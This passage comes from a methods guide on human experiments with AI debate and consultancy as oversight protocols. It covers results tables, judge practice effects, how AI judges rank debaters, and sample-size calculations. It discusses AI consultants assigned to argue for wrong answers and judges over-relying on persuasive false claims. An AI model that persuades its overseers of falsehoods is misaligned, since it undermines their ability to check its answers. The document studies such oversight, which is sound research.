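| 3 | 16 | 170 | A prompt that encouraged more conflict |
| 4 | 16 | 336 | Debaters revised speeches after criticism; no consultancies |
| 5 | 32 | 578 | Short speeches against long ones |
| 6 | 16 | 318 | Equal words per round for debate and consultancy |
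| 7 | 16 | 241 | Interactive sessions only |
| 8 (main test) | 47 | 953 | The best of 16 drafts, static and interactive |

Accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. The researchers designed Experiment 6 to test whether debate had been winning only because its transcripts were longer. Debate still won when both protocols had the same number of words.

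If the two protocols were equally good, debate would come out ahead in all seven comparisons only about once in 128 attempts. That figure is rough because the same people judged throughout, but the result is still good evidence that debate keeps its lead when the prompt, the length of speeches or the way the software picks drafts changes.

These experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of any particular change. For example, Experiment 2 changed both the model and how the software chose speeches. The judges also became more experienced, and the questions differed each time, so an increase from 86% to 92% could come from easier questions. All eight experiments used hidden stories, quotations and GPT-4 models, so they can't show whether the lead depends on any of those.

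People did judge debates less accurately in a later experiment with weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any of the GPT-4 experiments. Researchers who want to replicate a finding about debate should probably worry about the quality of the arguments before worrying about the word limit.

### When practice changes which display is best

Judges can also change during a study. Jain and colleagues found in their original ten-group experiment that showing evidence without a verdict helped people check sentences. They later ran another wave with people from the same pool, many of whom had become more practised. Unassisted accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the later one.

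On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the results were quite different from before:

| Display | Original experiment | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3%, significantly better than no help | No significant difference from no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No significant difference from no help | 70.0%, significantly worse than no help |

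Evidence had stopped helping, and the fullest display had become harmful. A company that chose its interface based on the original experiment and kept the same reviewers for a few months might end up with an interface that no longer helped.

One possible explanation is that practised people can find the evidence themselves, so the assistant saves them little work but can still mislead them with wrong verdicts. The 70.0% scored with the fullest display is close to the 69.8% that people had scored earlier with the same display minus the confidence score. People using the fullest display seem to have gained almost nothing from the practice that helped others work alone.

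Jain and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to practise, so the people who came back may have been better at the task to begin with. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. In the later wave, people could take part in more than one condition, so someone in the unassisted group might already have learned from the assistant's searches.

The later wave also averaged 471 people per condition, compared with 72 in the original experiment, so it could detect a four-point loss that the original might easily have missed.

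Practice can raise scores without changing how the displays compare. In the single-turn debate study, workers improved by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, and the gains were similar with all three displays.

A proper test would give a random half of the judges extensive practice without AI, then randomly assign every judge to a display. If that is too expensive, researchers can at least let judges practise until their accuracy levels off, and check whether the effect of the display differs between the first and second halves of the study.

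### When the ranking of models changes

Designers may also want to know whether the best model on a benchmark is still the best when people use it. Having people use the models can change their scores a lot without changing their ranking. For example, the free-chat results from Chang and colleagues could mean that the gap between GPT-4o and the weaker Llama model narrows when people use them, but the results don't show that people did better with Llama.

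Khan and colleagues' debates give stronger evidence that rankings depend on the judge. They rated debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which a player gains points by winning and gains more for beating a strong opponent. The average ratings from three AI judges were 141 for their best GPT-4-Turbo debater, 79 for a version of Claude 2.1 and −60 for a version of GPT-3.5.

The formula for these ratings implies that the Claude debater should beat the GPT-3.5 one about 69% of the time. But when people judged debates between two copies of the same model, they were about equally accurate with either model. The researchers conclude that people and AI judges differ in what persuades them. However, the gap between the models disappeared with human judges but did not reverse, and accuracy with two matched debaters doesn't measure quite the same thing as a rating.

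The debaters' ranking depended on which AI model judged them. A Claude 2.1 debater that chose the best of 16 drafts came fourth out of 20 when GPT-4-Turbo judged and eighth when GPT-3.5 did. A GPT-4-Turbo debater that used both drafts and critiques came eighth when GPT-4-Turbo judged and fourth when GPT-3.5 did.

Testing an interface feature on AI judges can also give the wrong result for people. Letting the judge question the debaters made AI judges less accurate but didn't affect people's accuracy. AI judges are useful for finding broken prompts before a study begins, but researchers shouldn't use them to choose between screen designs for people.

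### Designing the test

#### Start with a pilot

A pilot should show whether there is room for the screen to make a difference. If people already get 95% of the questions right, a better screen can add at most 5 percentage points. If almost nobody succeeds with any screen, the questions may be too hard or the arguments too weak. The pilot can also show how often the AI is wrong and how long people need for each case.

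Using a pilot to choose judges can limit who the results apply to. For the two-turn study, Parrish and colleagues kept the half of their judges who had done best with access to the story. This probably reduced careless answers, but people who are good at finding answers in a story may also need arguments less. The results then apply to strong readers, who may not be the people who eventually do the judging.

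#### Change one thing at a time

If the new screen adds a panel for context, it should keep the old screen's type size, model and time limit. Researchers can test the panel by showing the same saved transcripts to a group that has it and a group that doesn't. Testing the ability to ask for context requires live sessions, and researchers should record how much extra text people read. A third group could automatically see the same amount of extra text, which would separate the benefit of choosing context from the benefit of reading more.

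#### Cross the screen with the protocol

A factorial test covers every combination of the factors being varied. Two protocols and two interfaces, for example, make four combinations, or cells. Khan and colleagues used this design in their main test, with a static and an interactive version of each protocol.

The two-turn study had three factors with two versions of each, which made eight cells. Judges saw extracts with or without arguments. They answered once after the first turn and again after the second. The payment rules encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, or 75% sure in a later version. The table shows how often they were right when they did give an answer, calculated from the reported shares:

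| | First answer, 60% rule | Second answer, 60% rule | First answer, 75% rule | Second answer, 75% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts only | 81% | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Extracts and arguments | 78% | 78% | 82% | 83% |

Arguments lowered accuracy by about three points under the first payment rule and made no difference under the second. Neither the effect of the arguments nor its change between the two rules was statistically significant. If the difference is real, whether arguments lower accuracy depends on the payment rule.

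The study was too small to rule out such an effect. We can infer from the statistics that the analysis included only about 13 judges. The stricter rule also came later, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of practice. A new study should randomly assign the payment rules and run both at the same time.

#### Decide what each judge sees

Khan and colleagues assigned questions to protocols differently for each judge, using a pattern called a Latin square. Every question appeared under every protocol over the whole study, but no judge saw the same question twice, so a protocol couldn't score higher just because it was assigned easier questions.

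When researchers compare two screens, it's usually better for each judge to use only one. Someone who has used a button that shows the text around a quotation may start asking for context on the screen without it. Each judge can still do both debates and consultancies, which gives an estimate of how much better that judge does in debates. Researchers can then average these estimates for each screen and compare the averages. A judge who is unusually good at both tasks won't distort the comparison much.

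Khan and colleagues also assigned right and wrong consultants at random instead of giving every judge exactly half of each. With an even split, a judge who noticed that the last five consultants had all seemed honest could guess that the next ones would be lying. Random assignment left some judges with uneven numbers, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for right and wrong consultants and averaged the two.

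#### Separate the cases where the AI was right

Total accuracy can hide over-reliance, so researchers should plan from the start to report results separately for cases where the AI argues for the right answer and cases where it argues for the wrong one, and to test whether the interface affects them differently. In consultancy, the split depends on whether the consultant had to defend the right or wrong answer. Every debate includes both, so researchers can check which side won and how confident the judge was.

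Judges' initial confidence can also affect the result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that when people weren't confident, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. An interface tested on hidden stories, where most people start near 50%, may therefore seem to protect judges from false claims less well than it would in a field they know. Researchers can check for this if they record each judge's initial confidence.

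### How many judgments the test needs

Studies usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To tell an accuracy of p₁ from an accuracy of p₂, the number of independent judgments needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

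The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For accuracies of 84% and 74%, as in Michael and colleagues' human sessions, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.01 ≈ 256.

A slightly more precise version of the formula gives 260. Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, so they had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points.

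An interaction needs more data because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Suppose debate leads by ten points on one screen and not at all on the other. The calculation now includes the uncertainty in four cells, which roughly doubles the number needed in each:

| What the study should detect | Judgments per cell | Cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ten-point lead on one screen | 260 | 2 | 520 |
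| A ten-point change in the lead between screens | 520 | 4 | 2,080 |
| A five-point change in the lead between screens | 2,080 | 4 | 8,320 |

Khan and colleagues' main test had about 240 judgments per cell. That is nearly enough to detect a ten-point lead for debate in either the static or the interactive version, but less than half of what is needed to detect a ten-point difference in that lead between versions. The lead could have differed by about nine points without the difference being statistically significant.

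Showing a true reversal is even harder, because researchers have to establish that one method does better on the first screen and the other on the second. In the invented example at the start of this section, consultancy beats debate by 82% to 78% on screen 2. Confirming that four-point difference alone would take nearly 1,600 judgments per cell.

A study also needs more judgments if it focuses on cases where the AI is wrong. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, collecting 260 judgments of wrong verdicts takes 1,300 judgments per condition. Including a higher share of wrong verdicts reduces that total but may make judges unusually wary.

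#### Judgments are rarely independent

Twenty answers from one person provide less information than one answer each from 20 people, because a careful judge tends to do well on all of them. If each judge gives m answers in a condition, and two answers from the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 answers per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the study needs about 510 judgments instead of 260. The factor can be smaller if every judge tries both protocols, because differences in skill then partly cancel out. A pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation.

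Questions cause the same problem. Khan and colleagues' main test collected 953 judgments on only 47 questions, so each question received about 20. More judges would have given a better estimate for those 47 questions, but not much more information about how debate works on other questions. Once several people have judged each question, the money is usually better spent on new questions.

Few research groups can collect 2,000 judgments plus the extra needed to account for these correlations. A smaller study can still be useful if it reports the change in the lead with its confidence interval. Readers learn much more from "Debate's lead was 2 points smaller on the new screen, with a 95% interval from 12 points smaller to 8 points larger" than from "we found no interaction", and later studies can combine such estimates.
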